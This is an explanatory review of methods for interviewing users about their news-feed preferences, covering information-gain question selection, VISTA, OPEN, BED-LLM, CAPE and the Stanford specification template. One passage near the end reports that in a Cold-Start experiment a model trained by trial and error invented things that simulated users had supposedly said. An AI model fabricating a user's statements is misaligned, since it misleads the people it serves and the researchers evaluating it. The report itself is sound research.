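Suppose someone is making a gardening feed and has reached the stage about topics, whose goals cover neighbouring topics, subtopics and exclusions. The person says they would like recipes for home-grown vegetables. The check returns NO because subtopics and exclusions remain. They then say they don't mind which kinds of gardening appear, which settles subtopics. The interviewer asks what to leave out, and they reply "the arguments". That is vague, so the check returns NO again and the interviewer asks which arguments they mean. If they answer "pesticides, mostly", the stage can end. If they say "oh, just the usual", the model has to judge whether another question would be repetitive.

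The first version of the check required an answer to every question in the stage's goals, and its only exits were for the user to decline a question or ask to proceed. Most people in a paid study probably do neither. Popowski and colleagues found that the interview kept moving towards more specific feeds "without a principled stopping point". When they revised the system, they added exits for repetition, excess detail and repeated lack of preference.

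Some participants in the later study still found their interview feeds too narrow, and one called theirs "extremely repetitive". Popowski and colleagues had revised several other parts of the system at the same time, so the study can't show how much the new exits helped. They suggest that the interviewer should also make it clearer that users can push back when questions become too specific.

The check doesn't cover conflicts between answers, so someone who has ruled out politics and asked for council news could pass it if each answer was clear. A NO comes without an explanation, so the interviewing model has to infer what is missing. The model also has no access to the available posts, so it can't determine how specific an answer needs to be. "Science news" may be precise enough if there are a few dozen science posts, but far too broad if there are thousands.

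The check measures whether the person has answered the questions, but it doesn't estimate whether another answer would change the feed. Some other systems stop when no remaining question has enough expected information gain (the average reduction in uncertainty about the person).

### What follow-ups add to an interview

Each follow-up takes time, and the interviewer's slow responses annoyed some of the Stanford participants. So it is worth checking what the extra questions achieve.

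Follow-up questions get people to say more. Survey researchers had some evidence that flexible interviewing helps before language models existed. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) cites earlier studies in which interviewers improved the quality of the data by engaging with respondents' questions instead of sticking to a script. More recently, the economists Felix Chopra and Ingar Haaland found that AI-led interviews produced richer answers than open-ended survey questions did, and uncovered themes that a fixed set of questions missed.

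More words don't always mean more information. In the experiment by Guven and colleagues, students wrote about 65% more text for the AI interviewers than for the human ones, but they were answering many more questions, so their answers were shorter. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, though their study was too small to rule out a fairly large one.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger, preregistered comparison in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*. They randomly assigned American homeowners to one of two interviews about buying windows and doors. In the adaptive version, which 139 people completed, a language model asked follow-up questions on each topic until it had covered a list of themes. In the static version, which 154 completed, participants saw a fixed question listing much the same themes and recorded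 a single spoken answer.

People said considerably more when they were asked follow-up questions. When describing how they had bought windows, people in the adaptive interviews covered an average of 7.3 out of nine themes, compared with 5.9 in the static ones. They used about 950 words over the whole interview instead of 610, and enjoyed it just as much. Deng and colleagues counted 238 distinct customer needs, such as lower energy bills, across the adaptive interviews and 188 across the static ones.

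Adaptive interviews had no advantage in a short section on how people used and felt about their windows. The section had only three themes, and nearly everyone covered all three without prompting. Deng and colleagues also limited the AI interviewer to three turns there. Follow-ups add little when a topic is simple enough to cover in one answer.

These results are somewhat encouraging for feeds, since the articulation gap is mostly things people forget to mention. However, the adaptive interviews involved about 30 turns and the static ones about eight, so part of the benefit may have come from asking more questions rather than from basing them on earlier answers. The adaptive interviews still covered more themes in three of the four sections after Deng and colleagues adjusted for how much people said, which suggests that the extra length doesn't explain the whole benefit.

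### Whether follow-ups improve predictions

After a feed interview, the system must use the answers to predict which posts the person will like. Deng and colleagues tested something similar by giving a language model each person's transcript, demographic details and answers to some personality questions. The model predicted how the person would rate two mailers and two television-style commercials on a scale from 1 to 5.

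Predictions were almost equally accurate after adaptive and static interviews. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means ratings at opposite ends of the scale, the adaptive interviews scored 0.743 and the static ones 0.742, which are both average errors of about one point on the five-point scale. Demographic details alone scored 0.731 for the adaptive group and 0.726 for the static group, so even a half-hour interview added very little.

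Deng and colleagues offer two explanations. People's reactions to an advertisement often depended on things that an interview about windows did not cover. People also reacted quickly to what they saw in the advertisement, while the model imitating them gave more analytical explanations and relied more on what they had told the interviewer. Better follow-ups produce more considered accounts of past decisions, which may not help much in predicting a quick reaction.

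Su and colleagues looked for the point at which information is lost. Forty-six adults typed answers to ten open questions from a language model about topics such as their fears, their relationships and how they cope with stress. The model then asked three to five follow-ups based on their answers and wrote a summary of the person. The interview took about an hour. The participants then answered 25 questions about dilemmas with no correct answer, such as how to treat a friend who keeps cancelling plans.

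GPT-5 then tried to predict each person's answers from different parts of the interview. As a control, it also answered the questions without any information about the person. A second control used the most common answer among the other participants.

| Basis for the prediction | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 46 | 0.392 |
| Ten main answers | 46 | 0.395 |
| Main answers and adaptive follow-ups | 46 | 0.400 |
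| The interviewer's summary | 46 | 0.388 |
| Most common answer among the others | 46 | 0.407 |
| Main answers and adaptive follow-ups, second group of participants | 26 | 0.402 |
| Main answers and fixed follow-ups, second group of participants | 26 | 0.394 |

An hour of interviewing therefore made no reliable difference. The last two rows show the direct test of follow-ups. The 26 people in the second group also answered the same four fixed questions, one of which asked them to name a principle they usually followed and describe a time they had broken it. Predictions based on the adaptive follow-ups were more accurate for 12 people, and predictions based on the fixed questions were more accurate for 14.

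This comparison is in one way fairer than Deng and colleagues', because the same people answered both sets of follow-ups and the numbers of questions were similar. But the fixed questions came after the dilemmas, which might have influenced the answers, and they produced somewhat less text.

### What the transcripts were missing

Su and colleagues used another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to examine 453 wrong predictions that GPT-5 had made from full transcripts. In 85% of them, Claude found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the other options. It attributed about 4% to GPT-5 overlooking relevant evidence, another 4% to failing to connect several pieces of evidence, and 7% to drawing the wrong conclusion from the right passage. In this last group, GPT-5 tended to predict that people would follow rules and preserve harmony. For example, it predicted that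 people would talk things through with the unreliable friend when they had chosen to step back or set a boundary.

An auditor who knows the answer may judge the evidence differently, so Claude also examined the transcripts without seeing any answers or predictions. It considered all 782 pairings of a participant with a multiple-choice dilemma. It found relevant evidence in 52% of them, but an explicit statement about that sort of situation in only nine pairings. Where there was evidence, the option it favoured matched the participant's actual answer 35% of the time, while the most common answer among the other participants matched it 48% of the time. A second model, from OpenAI, reached similar conclusions in both audits, though no human checked either set of labels.

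The follow-ups did help with another task. GPT-5 made two guesses at each person's Myers–Briggs type, a popular classification of personality into 16 types. One of the guesses was right for 33% of people when it used the main answers alone, and for 54% when it also used the adaptive follow-ups. In the second group, it guessed correctly for 17 of the 26 people when it used the adaptive follow-ups, compared with 12 when it used the fixed ones. However, accuracy on the Big Five, a more established set of personality traits, hardly changed.

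Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews reveal people's traits but not the rules they use to make decisions. For instance, a person may describe themselves as loyal without saying how many cancelled dinners they will put up with.

The dilemmas themselves may explain some of the difficulty. Su and colleagues asked five pairs of questions that presented the same trade-off in different ways, and participants took the same position on both in only about a third of cases. If people don't have a settled rule for such choices, interviewing them can't reveal one. The poor predictions are therefore weaker evidence against follow-ups in general.

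### How far the results apply to feeds

Follow-ups will probably work better for feeds than for dilemmas, because choosing what to read is not a moral problem and a feed interview asks about the choice itself. Su and colleagues' interviewer asked about a person's life, and the model had to infer what they would do about an unreliable friend. The Stanford interviewer asked which sports someone wanted, and the system then ranked posts about sport, which left the model far less to infer because the answer applied directly to the posts.

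The samples are also small. With 26 people, the results are consistent with adaptive follow-ups being anywhere from about three percentage points worse than fixed ones to about four points better. A four-point improvement would be worth having in a feed that someone reads every day.

Su and colleagues propose asking questions closer to the decision, using short scenarios with the same kind of trade-off and asking what people did in the past. Deng and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they told the model how a person had responded to one of the commercials, it predicted the response to the other more accurately, and the same was true of the mailers. The accuracy of the ratings rose from 0.743 to 0.787, a much bigger gain than the whole interview had produced. For a feed, the equivalent would be showing someone a post and asking for their reaction.

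Closer questions don't always help. Knowing how people had ranked one set of marketing claims did not reliably improve predictions of how they would rank another. Su and colleagues' fixed follow-ups also asked about past compromises and broken rules. These follow-ups were closer to the dilemmas than most of the interview, but they still didn't help. Su and colleagues take this to mean the questions have to be closer still.

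None of these experiments tested follow-ups in a feed interview, and the Stanford comparison with written descriptions can't separate the effect of follow-ups from that of the main questions. To separate them, someone would have to interview people, build one feed from the answers to the main questions and another from all the answers, and see which they preferred.

For now, an interviewer could decide whether to ask a follow-up by considering whether the likely answers would put different posts at the top of the feed. For the participant in Northeast Ohio, almost any other answer would have produced a different feed. Asking why they cared about their community might have led to a more interesting discussion, but they would probably have got the same posts about road work.

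## Choosing the next question by how much it would reveal

A system has to estimate how a person might answer a question to predict whether asking it could change the feed. The Stanford interviewer doesn't do this. Other systems assign a probability to each thing the person might want, calculate how each possible answer would change those probabilities, and ask the question expected to reveal the most.

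### Entropy and expected information gain

Suppose someone types "I like tennis articles". They might mean match results, advice on improving their serve, gossip about players, or satire. A system that knows nothing else about them could give each interpretation a probability of one quarter.

Entropy measures how uncertain the system is. If θ stands for what the person wants and p(θ) for the probability the system gives it, the entropy is

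H(θ) = −Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ)

Entropy is measured in bits. Four equally likely readings have an entropy of 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions would always identify the right one. If the system were 97% sure that the person meant results and gave 1% to each of the other three readings, the entropy would be about 0.24 bits.

Expected information gain (EIG) is the average amount by which an answer would reduce the entropy:

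EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ p(y | q) H(θ | y, q)

Here q is the question, y is a possible answer, p(y | q) is the probability of that answer, and H(θ | y, q) is the entropy that would remain after that answer. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in 1956 for choosing scientific experiments.

Suppose the system asks, "Do you read about tennis mainly to be amused?" Readers who want gossip or satire would say yes, and the others would say no. Either answer leaves two readings, which have an entropy of 1 bit, so the system gains 1 bit of information by asking.

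The answer to "Do you want to improve your own serve?" is yes under only one of the four readings. A yes would identify that reading, but the chance of a yes is only one in four. A no would leave three readings and an entropy of 1.58 bits. On average, the question would reduce the entropy from 2 bits to 0.75 × 1.58, or 1.19 bits, a gain of 0.81 bits.

People also misread questions and click the wrong button. If 10% of answers are wrong, a yes to the question about amusement no longer rules anything out. It raises the probability of gossip and satire to 45% each and lowers that of results and serving advice to 5% each. That leaves 1.47 bits of uncertainty, so the gain falls to 0.53 bits.

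| Question | Readings it is true of | Gain if all answers are right | Gain if 10% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you read about tennis mainly to be amused? | Gossip, satire | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Do you want to improve your own serve? | Serving advice | 0.81 bits | 0.41 bits |
| Do you usually read in the morning? | Unrelated to any of them | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The last question gains nothing even if the system has no idea what the person will reply. A second way of writing the same quantity makes the reason clearer:

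EIG(q) = H(y | q) − Σ p(θ) H(y | θ, q)

The first term is the uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the person's preferences were already known. For the question about mornings, the two are equal and cancel out.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) point out in *BED-LLM* that several earlier systems used only the first term, the uncertainty of the answer. Such a system might ask a film fan about their favourite ice cream, because the answer is so hard to predict. They illustrate the problem with a game in which the system has to guess a famous person. "Is this person European?" has an answer uncertainty of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the system knew who the person was, so the question gains 0.80 bits. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an answer uncertainty of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain, because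 knowing that the person is Barack Obama hardly helps predict the answer.

### Information that changes no ranking

Even a question with a high information gain may not improve the ranking. Suppose the service has only match reports and coaching articles today. Whichever it puts first has a 25% chance of being what the tennis reader wants.

If the reader says they want to be amused, neither kind of article suits them. If they say they don't, they are equally likely to want either. So the system has no reason to change the order, and the chance of success stays at 25% on average. The question about serving gives less information but is more useful. After a yes, the system puts a coaching article first and is certain to be right. After a no, it puts a match report first and has one chance in three of being right. The overall chance of success rises to 50%.

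The most direct remedy is to score a question by how much it would improve the ranking:

value(q) = Σ p(y | q) max E[u(r, θ) | y, q] − max E[u(r, θ)]

In this formula, u(r, θ) is how good the ranking r would be for someone who wants θ, E is the average over what they might want, and max picks the best ranking. The serve question has a value of 0.25 and the amusement question has 0. The drawback is that the system must score every ranking, and must find the best one again for each possible answer to each candidate question.

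Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, take a cheaper course. Their system, published in October 2026, scores a question by how much it reveals about the answers the system will eventually have to predict, which they call target answers. The measure is expected predictive information gain. For a single target answer t it is

EPIG(q) = H(t) − Σ p(y | q) H(t | y, q)

If the target is whether the tennis reader would want a coaching article, the serve question scores 0.81 bits and the amusement question 0.31. Once the reader has said they want to be amused, asking whether they prefer gossip or satire would give a full bit about the reader but nothing about the coaching article. Facts about the person that don't affect the predictions therefore add nothing to the score. The score still doesn't quite measure a question's value to the ranking, since the amusement question gets 0.31 bits without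 improving the choice of top article.

### How VISTA chooses questions and when it stops

VISTA describes a person with 32 numbers and keeps an average and a margin of uncertainty for each. It learns what the numbers mean from other people's survey answers. To choose a question, it draws 64 possible versions of the person from these distributions and predicts how each version would answer every remaining question and every target. It then asks the question whose answer would reveal the most about the targets. After the person replies, a neural network updates the 32 averages and margins in a single step.

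The interview stops when the best remaining question scores less than a set fraction of what the best first question scored for that person. Xu and colleagues choose the fraction using a separate group of respondents. People whose early answers reveal more get shorter interviews.

They tested this by replaying recorded answers to the World Values Survey from 848 people in the United States and Britain. The system could choose from 131 questions, asked at most ten, and then predicted eight answers it had not seen. They measured success as a share of the improvement that a person's complete set of answers would bring. One question brought 43.5% of that improvement, and two brought 70.1%. VISTA stopped after 8.1 questions on average, by which point it had reached 93.5%.

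The comparison was a standard adaptive test of the kind used in exams, which places each person on a single scale and stops when it has located them precisely enough. It used 6.7 questions on average and achieved 31.2%, or 42.2% with the most favourable stopping threshold. A single scale is less suited to opinions about religion, immigration and science than to arithmetic.

The difference is smaller in absolute terms. VISTA's predictions of users' answers were 1.65 percentage points more accurate than those of the adaptive test with its best threshold. If both percentages refer to the same full improvement, even asking the entire questionnaire raised accuracy by only about three points.

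Results on other data were less impressive. On a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world, VISTA stopped after about a quarter of the 33 questions with 62.5% of the improvement. The adaptive test nearly always used its full ten questions and reached 58.3%, which is not reliably different from VISTA's result. On simulated food preferences, the adaptive test stopped after ten of 20 comparisons and VISTA after nearly 15, each with about 95% of the benefit it would get from all 20.

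In a feed interview, the targets could be the person's reactions to a sample of the posts to be ranked. If hardly any of the available posts were sarcastic, questions about sarcasm would reveal little about those reactions, so the system could stop asking them.

### Weighing features of news articles

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) combines these calculations with a language model in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 first lists ten features of news articles that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance. OPEN then creates many imaginary readers, called personas. Each persona has a weight for every feature, positive if they like it and negative if they don't. The weights vary more between personas for features GPT-4 ranked higher.

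In each question, the user chooses between two kinds of article, each with two of the ten features. Ten features give 45 such kinds, and so 990 possible pairs. OPEN computes the expected information gain of these pairs and chooses the pair with the highest. GPT-4 then turns that pair into a question in ordinary language and makes up an example article for each option.

To update its beliefs, OPEN needs the probability that a persona would choose option a over option b. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for choices between two things:

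p(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

A persona scores an option by adding up its weights for the option's features. If a persona scores a science article 1 and a celebrity article −1, the difference of 2 means it would choose science 88% of the time. If the real reader chooses the celebrity article, OPEN multiplies this persona's influence by 0.12. It then draws a new set of personas resembling those that predicted the answer well.

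Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 people in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. OPEN's predictions improved more, and sooner, than GPT-4's did when GPT-4 asked its own questions and predicted the choices from the transcript, even when those questions were open-ended in the style of GATE. One participant complained that the GPT-4 chatbot behaved "as though it had its own 'agenda'".

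Part of the advantage came from how OPEN made predictions. Its weighted features predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did from the same answers to OPEN's questions. Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features themselves, but these rankings predicted their choices poorly. Someone may know that they care more about politics than cooking without knowing by how much, and the amount matters when an article about a politician's cookbook competes with one about an election.

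The wording of the questions also mattered. OPEN learned much less about people when they saw the raw lists of features instead of GPT-4's questions, and one participant said they had been "thoroughly confused".

### Searching for the best item

A system that only needs to find one good restaurant does not have to learn everything about the diner. *Bayesian Optimization with LLM-Based Acquisition Functions for Natural Language Preference Elicitation* (Austin, Korikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces PEBOL, which is built for this kind of search. For each item, PEBOL keeps a separate belief about how much the person would like it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

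PEBOL represents its belief about how much the person will like each item with two numbers, α and β, and the expected liking is α / (α + β). Both start at 1, so every item begins at 0.5. PEBOL then picks an item that the person will probably like or one whose estimate is still very uncertain. A language model finds a short description of an aspect of that item that PEBOL has not asked about yet, such as "patriotic", and asks whether the person likes films of that kind.

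If the user answers yes, a second model estimates the probability w that each item's description implies the aspect. If the user answers no, w is the probability that the description implies the opposite. PEBOL then adds w to the item's α and 1 − w to its β. For example, if the user wants a children's film and the model gives *The Lion King* a probability of 0.9 and *Titanic* 0.1, the expected liking of *The Lion King* rises from 0.5 to 0.63 and that of *Titanic* falls from 0.5 to 0.37.

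PEBOL picks items that are both promising and uncertain, rather than calculating information gain. This serves the same purpose as valuing a question by its effect on the decision, because it avoids asking about films the person would never choose.

Austin and colleagues simulated 100 users, each of whom liked one item out of 100. They scored each ranking as 1 divided by the position of the right item, or zero if it was outside the top ten. After ten questions, PEBOL averaged up to 0.27 for restaurants, slightly better than if it had always ranked the right one fourth. Google's Gemini-Pro, which had all the descriptions and chose its own questions, averaged 0.17. PEBOL's lead was smaller for films (0.18 against 0.15) and recipes (0.17 against 0.16).

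No rule for choosing items was consistently best, and the results overlapped a good deal. Telling the language model which aspects it had already asked about was much simpler and had a large effect. When Austin and colleagues removed this information, the restaurant score fell from 0.27 to 0.16.

### Written guesses about the person

OPEN can learn only about its ten features. BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, instead represents its beliefs as guesses in ordinary language, which can be about anything. In their test on film preferences, each guess was a paragraph describing someone's tastes. Each round has five steps:

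1. The language model writes a varied list of guesses that fit the conversation so far. In the film test the system aimed for at least five.
2. The system checks every guess against the earlier answers. It rejects a guess if someone with those tastes would have had less than a 20% chance of giving one of the answers, and gives equal weight to the rest.
3. The model proposes several questions. In the film test there were eight, each with four suggested answers and "none of the above".
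4. For every combination of guess and question, the system reads off the model's probability for each answer and calculates the expected information gain.
5. It asks the best question and keeps the guesses that fit the reply, adding new ones if there are too few.

Most of the evidence comes from 20 Questions, where a player tries to identify something by asking yes-or-no questions. Choudhury and colleagues had one language model ask and another answer, with 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things to identify. They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives the success rates when GPT-4o asked the questions.

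| How the system chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o simply asked an informative question | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Full BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Score based only on uncertainty about the answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| GPT-4o picked from the candidates by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Full score, but with the model's raw guesses | 25% | 52% | 19% |

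The formula helps only if the guesses are sound. For animals and things, the full calculation did worse than no calculation when it used guesses that the system had not checked against earlier answers.

The benefit was smaller for tastes in film, which are less clearly defined than animals. A language model wrote 200 profiles from real people's film ratings, and a simulated user with each profile answered five questions. BED-LLM's recommendations then suited the profiles better than those of a model that had simply asked questions. Choosing questions only by uncertainty about the answer brought no improvement. Answers to questions about taste are often unpredictable for reasons unrelated to the recommendation, so the second term of the formula matters more.

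The calculations also take time. With one open-weight model, 100 games about animals took nearly two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for simple prompting. This would be a drawback in a feed interview, because slow responses already annoyed some of the Stanford participants.

### Using what other people prefer

BED-LLM depends on the language model's idea of which tastes go together. The method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, called CAPE, learns this from other people's complete preference profiles. In one version it sorts people into types and updates the probability of each type after every answer:

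p(type | answers) ∝ p(type) × p(answer 1 | type) × p(answer 2 | type) × …

A recommender might serve two equally common types of reader. In the first type, 80% want detail and 70% want worked examples. In the second, the figures are 20% and 10%. Before any questions, a new reader has a 40% chance of wanting worked examples. If they say they want detail, the chance that they belong to the first type rises to 80%, and the chance that they want worked examples rises to 58%, even though the interviewer hasn't asked about examples.

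CAPE chooses among 15 predefined questions for each task, such as whether the user wants a conversational tone. It picks either the question that would reveal most about the user's type or the one whose answer is most uncertain, depending on which rule worked better in validation. In one example, CAPE asked about humour next if the simulated user liked a conversational tone, and about formal definitions if the user strongly disliked it. After five questions, CAPE predicts the whole profile, which a language model uses to write a response.

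In tests with simulated users, CAPE averaged 80.8 across four subjects, while a language model that had learned to ask questions by trial and error averaged 68.5. On this scale, 0 is the score for a response written without knowing any preferences, and 100 is the score for one written with the true profile. Using the average person's preferences, without asking anything, scored about 75.5, so five well-chosen questions added only about five points.

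Even this gain came mainly from the learned connections between preferences, not from choosing the questions carefully. With those connections, five chosen questions did as well as six random ones. Without them, results barely rose above the average profile however many questions CAPE asked. A new feed service could use EIG to choose its questions, but it would have no collection of complete profiles from which to learn the connections.

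### Covering a pool of questions

*NBQ* (Shi and Wang, 2026), short for "next-best question", is a system for interviews such as those for dating services and jobs. It keeps track of topics instead of possible people. A language model divides the purpose of the interview into subtopics and writes a pool of questions (100 in the experiments). For each question, NBQ stores a number from 0 to 1 for how far the conversation has already answered it.

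One answer can count towards several questions. For example, a user's description of their ideal weekend also gives some evidence of whether they like company or being outdoors. NBQ estimates these overlaps beforehand by comparing the content that each question is likely to elicit. At every turn, it picks the question that should add the most coverage across the pool of questions.

It then subtracts what earlier answers already contributed. Suppose a new answer has a relevance of 0.6 to a question about social life, an earlier answer contributed 0.5 to the same question, and the two answers overlap by 0.4. The new answer adds 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

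Shi and Wang call the total coverage "information gain", but it is not a reduction in entropy. NBQ doesn't estimate how likely people are to give each answer. It may therefore select a question because the topic is central to the interview, even if nearly everyone would say yes. Its advantage is that people can answer in their own words, while BED-LLM and CAPE need a fixed set of possible answers.

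They tested the method on 120 artificial respondents by checking how many questions in a separate questionnaire a model could answer correctly from the interview. After five turns, the model answered about 85% correctly for the dating interviews and 87% for the job interviews. When the interview questions were picked at random from the same pool, it answered 74% and 78% correctly. With only three turns in the job interviews, the difference almost disappeared (71% against 70%), so a good pool accounts for much of the result.

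### Training a model to ask better questions

Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, do the computationally intensive calculation during training so that the system doesn't have to repeat it in every conversation. This is what "amortising" means in the title.

Hartmann and colleagues' method, published in July 2026, trains a language model on 20 Questions. From a given point in a game, the model produces several continuations. The training program scores the first question in each by its expected information gain, using the same procedure as BED-LLM, and adds a reward if the model identifies the answer within three turns. It then trains the model to make the higher-scoring continuations more likely. At first the model rarely guessed, so they began with only the reward for correct guesses and added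 information gain later.

The trained model simply asks a question when its turn comes, which costs less than a twenty-fifth as much as BED-LLM. Training more than doubled the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters, but for a model twice that size it added only 4.2 percentage points for animals and 1.8 for plants. The trained models beat BED-LLM in two of four comparisons.

The small model also became better at asking for information in a medical diagnosis test it had not trained on. Hartmann and colleagues did not test preferences. A model trained this way has no explicit list of guesses to inspect, which would make it harder to find out why it asked a user an odd question.

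### Where the calculations go wrong

All these scores depend on probabilities that may be poor. Choudhury and colleagues asked a language model 200 times for a random famous person who fitted two earlier answers, and it kept returning a handful of names, such as Vincent van Gogh. In another game, earlier answers had established that the person was a man associated with civil rights, but the model's guesses still included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. A similar model of feed users might put nearly all its probability on people who want informative, balanced news, and so give a low score to a question that would identify users who want something else.

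Trusting the answers too much is also harmful. If the system treats every answer as correct, one wrong click about amusement permanently rules out what the tennis reader wanted. A system that allows for a 10% error rate keeps the correct interpretation at 5% probability, and later answers can restore it.

The person may also want something that isn't on the list. Suppose the tennis reader is interested in the history of the game. They say no to amusement and no to serving advice, so the system concludes that they want match results, and its entropy falls to zero. Even if it allows for 10% errors, it gives match results a probability of 75%. A stopping rule may then end the interview because the remaining questions have low scores, when the actual problem is that none of them is about history.

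OPEN's features, CAPE's criteria and NBQ's pool are all fixed before the conversation starts. BED-LLM can write new guesses after each answer, and "none of the above" lets people reject its suggestions. An invitation to add anything else, like the one at the end of the Stanford interview, may help more than any of these formulas would predict, because a system can't assign a probability to a wish it hasn't listed.

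Most of the calculations also score each question only by what its own answer would reveal. "Which sports do you follow?" might score low by itself but make a much better second question possible. Planning several questions ahead would require the system to consider every sequence of answers.

Only Handa and colleagues put the chosen questions to real people. VISTA replayed recorded answers, and the other tests used language models as respondents. Simulated users can agree far too readily. In one of the *Cold-Start* experiments, in which the simulated users elaborated on their answers, the model trained by trial and error began inventing things they had supposedly said earlier, and they went along with it.

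Austin and colleagues tried to make their simulation more realistic by replacing a quarter or half of the answers with random ones, and PEBOL generally kept its lead. But real errors are not random. Someone who overstates their interest in serious news will probably do so each time the subject comes up, and a system that treats every answer as independent evidence will assign more and more confidence to the wrong conclusion.

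## Writing the answers up as a specification

OPEN and VISTA store what they learn about a person as numbers, while the Stanford feed interview stores it as text. GPT-5 writes this text at the end of the interview by filling in a template. Popowski and colleagues instruct the model to summarise the conversation faithfully, respect how strongly the user holds each preference, and describe the sorts of posts people really write on Bluesky.

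### The Stanford template

The specification starts with the feed's subject and purpose. It then describes four bands of acceptable posts, each with a range of scores, and lists posts to exclude and faults to penalise. A post with nothing in its favour scores zero even if it breaks no rule.

The examples in the table come from one participant's specification. That participant had asked only for "unbiased news" and well-sourced stories they could trust not to be fake or misleading.

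| Part of the template | Score | Which posts belong there | Example from the news feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.8–1.0 | The kinds the user most wants | A calm update on US politics in two to four sentences, with brief background and a link to a reputable source |
| Desirable and decent | 0.5–0.7 | Posts that meet the essential requirements but miss some other preferences | Facts and a link, but little background |
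| Acceptable | 0.3–0.5 | Posts that miss an essential requirement but still have some value | An accurate summary that names the outlet but has no link |
| Better than nothing | 0.1–0.2 | Posts with something good about them and nothing excluded | A bare fact, calmly worded, with no link or context |
| Avoid | 0 | Anything the user has ruled out | Rumours presented as fact |
| Penalise | No set amount | Posts with faults that should lower the score | Alarmist wording, clickbait or unexplained jargon |

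The bands specify how the ranking model should treat near misses, which make up much of a feed when few posts are ideal. The original request doesn't specify how far to mark down an accurate post for having no link, so the model would have to infer this without the bands.

The template still leaves some things open. A score of 0.5 belongs to two bands, so it doesn't show whether a post met the essential requirements. The template also doesn't set the size of the penalties, which can overlap with the bands. In the news specification, for example, a post with little background falls into the second band, but it also incurs a penalty if readers need the missing background to understand the story.

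### What the interview added to the news request

The participant's request was 29 words, and the specification was about 400. The biggest change is probably the focus on the United States, which the request did not mention. The specification allows international news in the feed only if it clearly affects the US.

Other additions spell out words the participant had used. "Well-sourced" became a link to a reputable source, with early reports labelled as uncertain. "Unbiased" became a penalty for partisan takes, culture-war framing and appeals to contact politicians. The specification also covers things the request did not mention, such as a preference for a calm tone and brief context, and a dislike of posts with too many statistics.

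Comparing the two texts doesn't show which details came from the participant and which came from GPT-5. The template calls for examples in every band, and a short interview is unlikely to cover what should score 0.4. In this specification, many of the lower examples look like the ideal post with something removed. The participant might well agree with these examples without having asked for them.

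The earlier version of the system produced two or three paragraphs instead of bands. These separated banned content from content that should only rank lower. The model's instructions were to infer general rules and avoid long lists of examples.

### How strongly the user holds each preference

The first version also had no importance ratings, which caused a problem that Popowski and colleagues call dilution. A short request sets priorities by leaving everything else out. Someone who writes only that they want positive posts has made positivity nearly the whole objective, but after an interview it may be one preference among a dozen. This happened to the participant whose request for positive posts turned into 170 words about high fashion. Another participant cared most about personal announcements such as weddings, but the interview feed gave them too little weight.

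In the revised system, the summary should use the ratings (mildly preferred, preferred or essential) to group the most important preferences and identify the marginal ones. Marginal preferences should only affect the order of posts that already qualify. Under the template, a post that misses a mild preference can still score 0.7, whereas one that misses an essential requirement can score 0.5 at most.

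GPT-5 doesn't always keep to this. The participant who wanted American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts marked that answer as "preferred", the middle level. The specification still excluded posts about any other sport unless they had a clear connection to the chosen leagues. A fan of the Buffalo Bills and Seattle Mariners marked a preference for factual wording as "essential", and that answer also became an exclusion, which removed hype and banter that contained no clear factual update. Both participants liked the results, so the stricter reading did no harm here, but it could harm someone who was less sure.

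Three levels also can't represent priorities that depend on circumstances. Someone may want jokes in most posts about their city but none in posts about a fatal fire. If they mark humour as essential, the fire report loses points for being serious, and if they mark it as mildly preferred, the rest of the feed may be dull. The ratings also don't determine which of two essential preferences should take priority when no post satisfies both.

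The text itself can do better by recording when a preference applies. One participant in the earlier study wanted empathy when the news was tough, and otherwise liked comedy if it wasn't mean-spirited. The specification kept this distinction, with an empathetic tone for hard news and hope or light humour elsewhere. But the interviewer had suggested empathy for tough news as one of several possible tones, and it can't anticipate every such condition. Ranking nine answers against one another could take as many as 36 pairwise comparisons, not counting exceptions. Popowski and colleagues think a complete account of someone's priorities would be too tiresome to give.

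### Checking and correcting the result

Users can correct the specification only before the system builds the feed, although Popowski and colleagues suggest that a more sophisticated version could let them revise it after seeing the feed.

A user's approval of the text is weak evidence that the feed will be good. In the earlier study, participants overwhelmingly approved specifications containing preferences they had not originally mentioned, but they did not reliably prefer the resulting feeds. Popowski and colleagues conclude that the new preferences were mostly real and that the system weighed them badly. Users can also easily agree with each sentence of a long description without noticing that the emphasis is wrong. *SciNUP* (Arustashvili and Balog, 2025) cites a music recommendation study that found only a weak correlation between how well a written profile seemed to represent people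 and how well it recommended songs.

Rewriting a description is also hard work. When Wang and colleagues had people write instructions for filtering YouTube comments, the filters reached 95% of their peak performance within about five minutes on average, and further editing improved them little. Participants tended to describe new kinds of unwanted comment instead of refining what they had already written, because refining took more thought. Some gave the model examples by pasting in comments that the filter had misjudged.

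People may find it easier to correct one statement at a time. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a program that learns from a person's choices between pairs of options. After each choice, it displays a few plain statements of what the choice suggests, such as that the person loves highly emotional films. In one version, the person keeps or removes each statement. In another, they can move it along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love".

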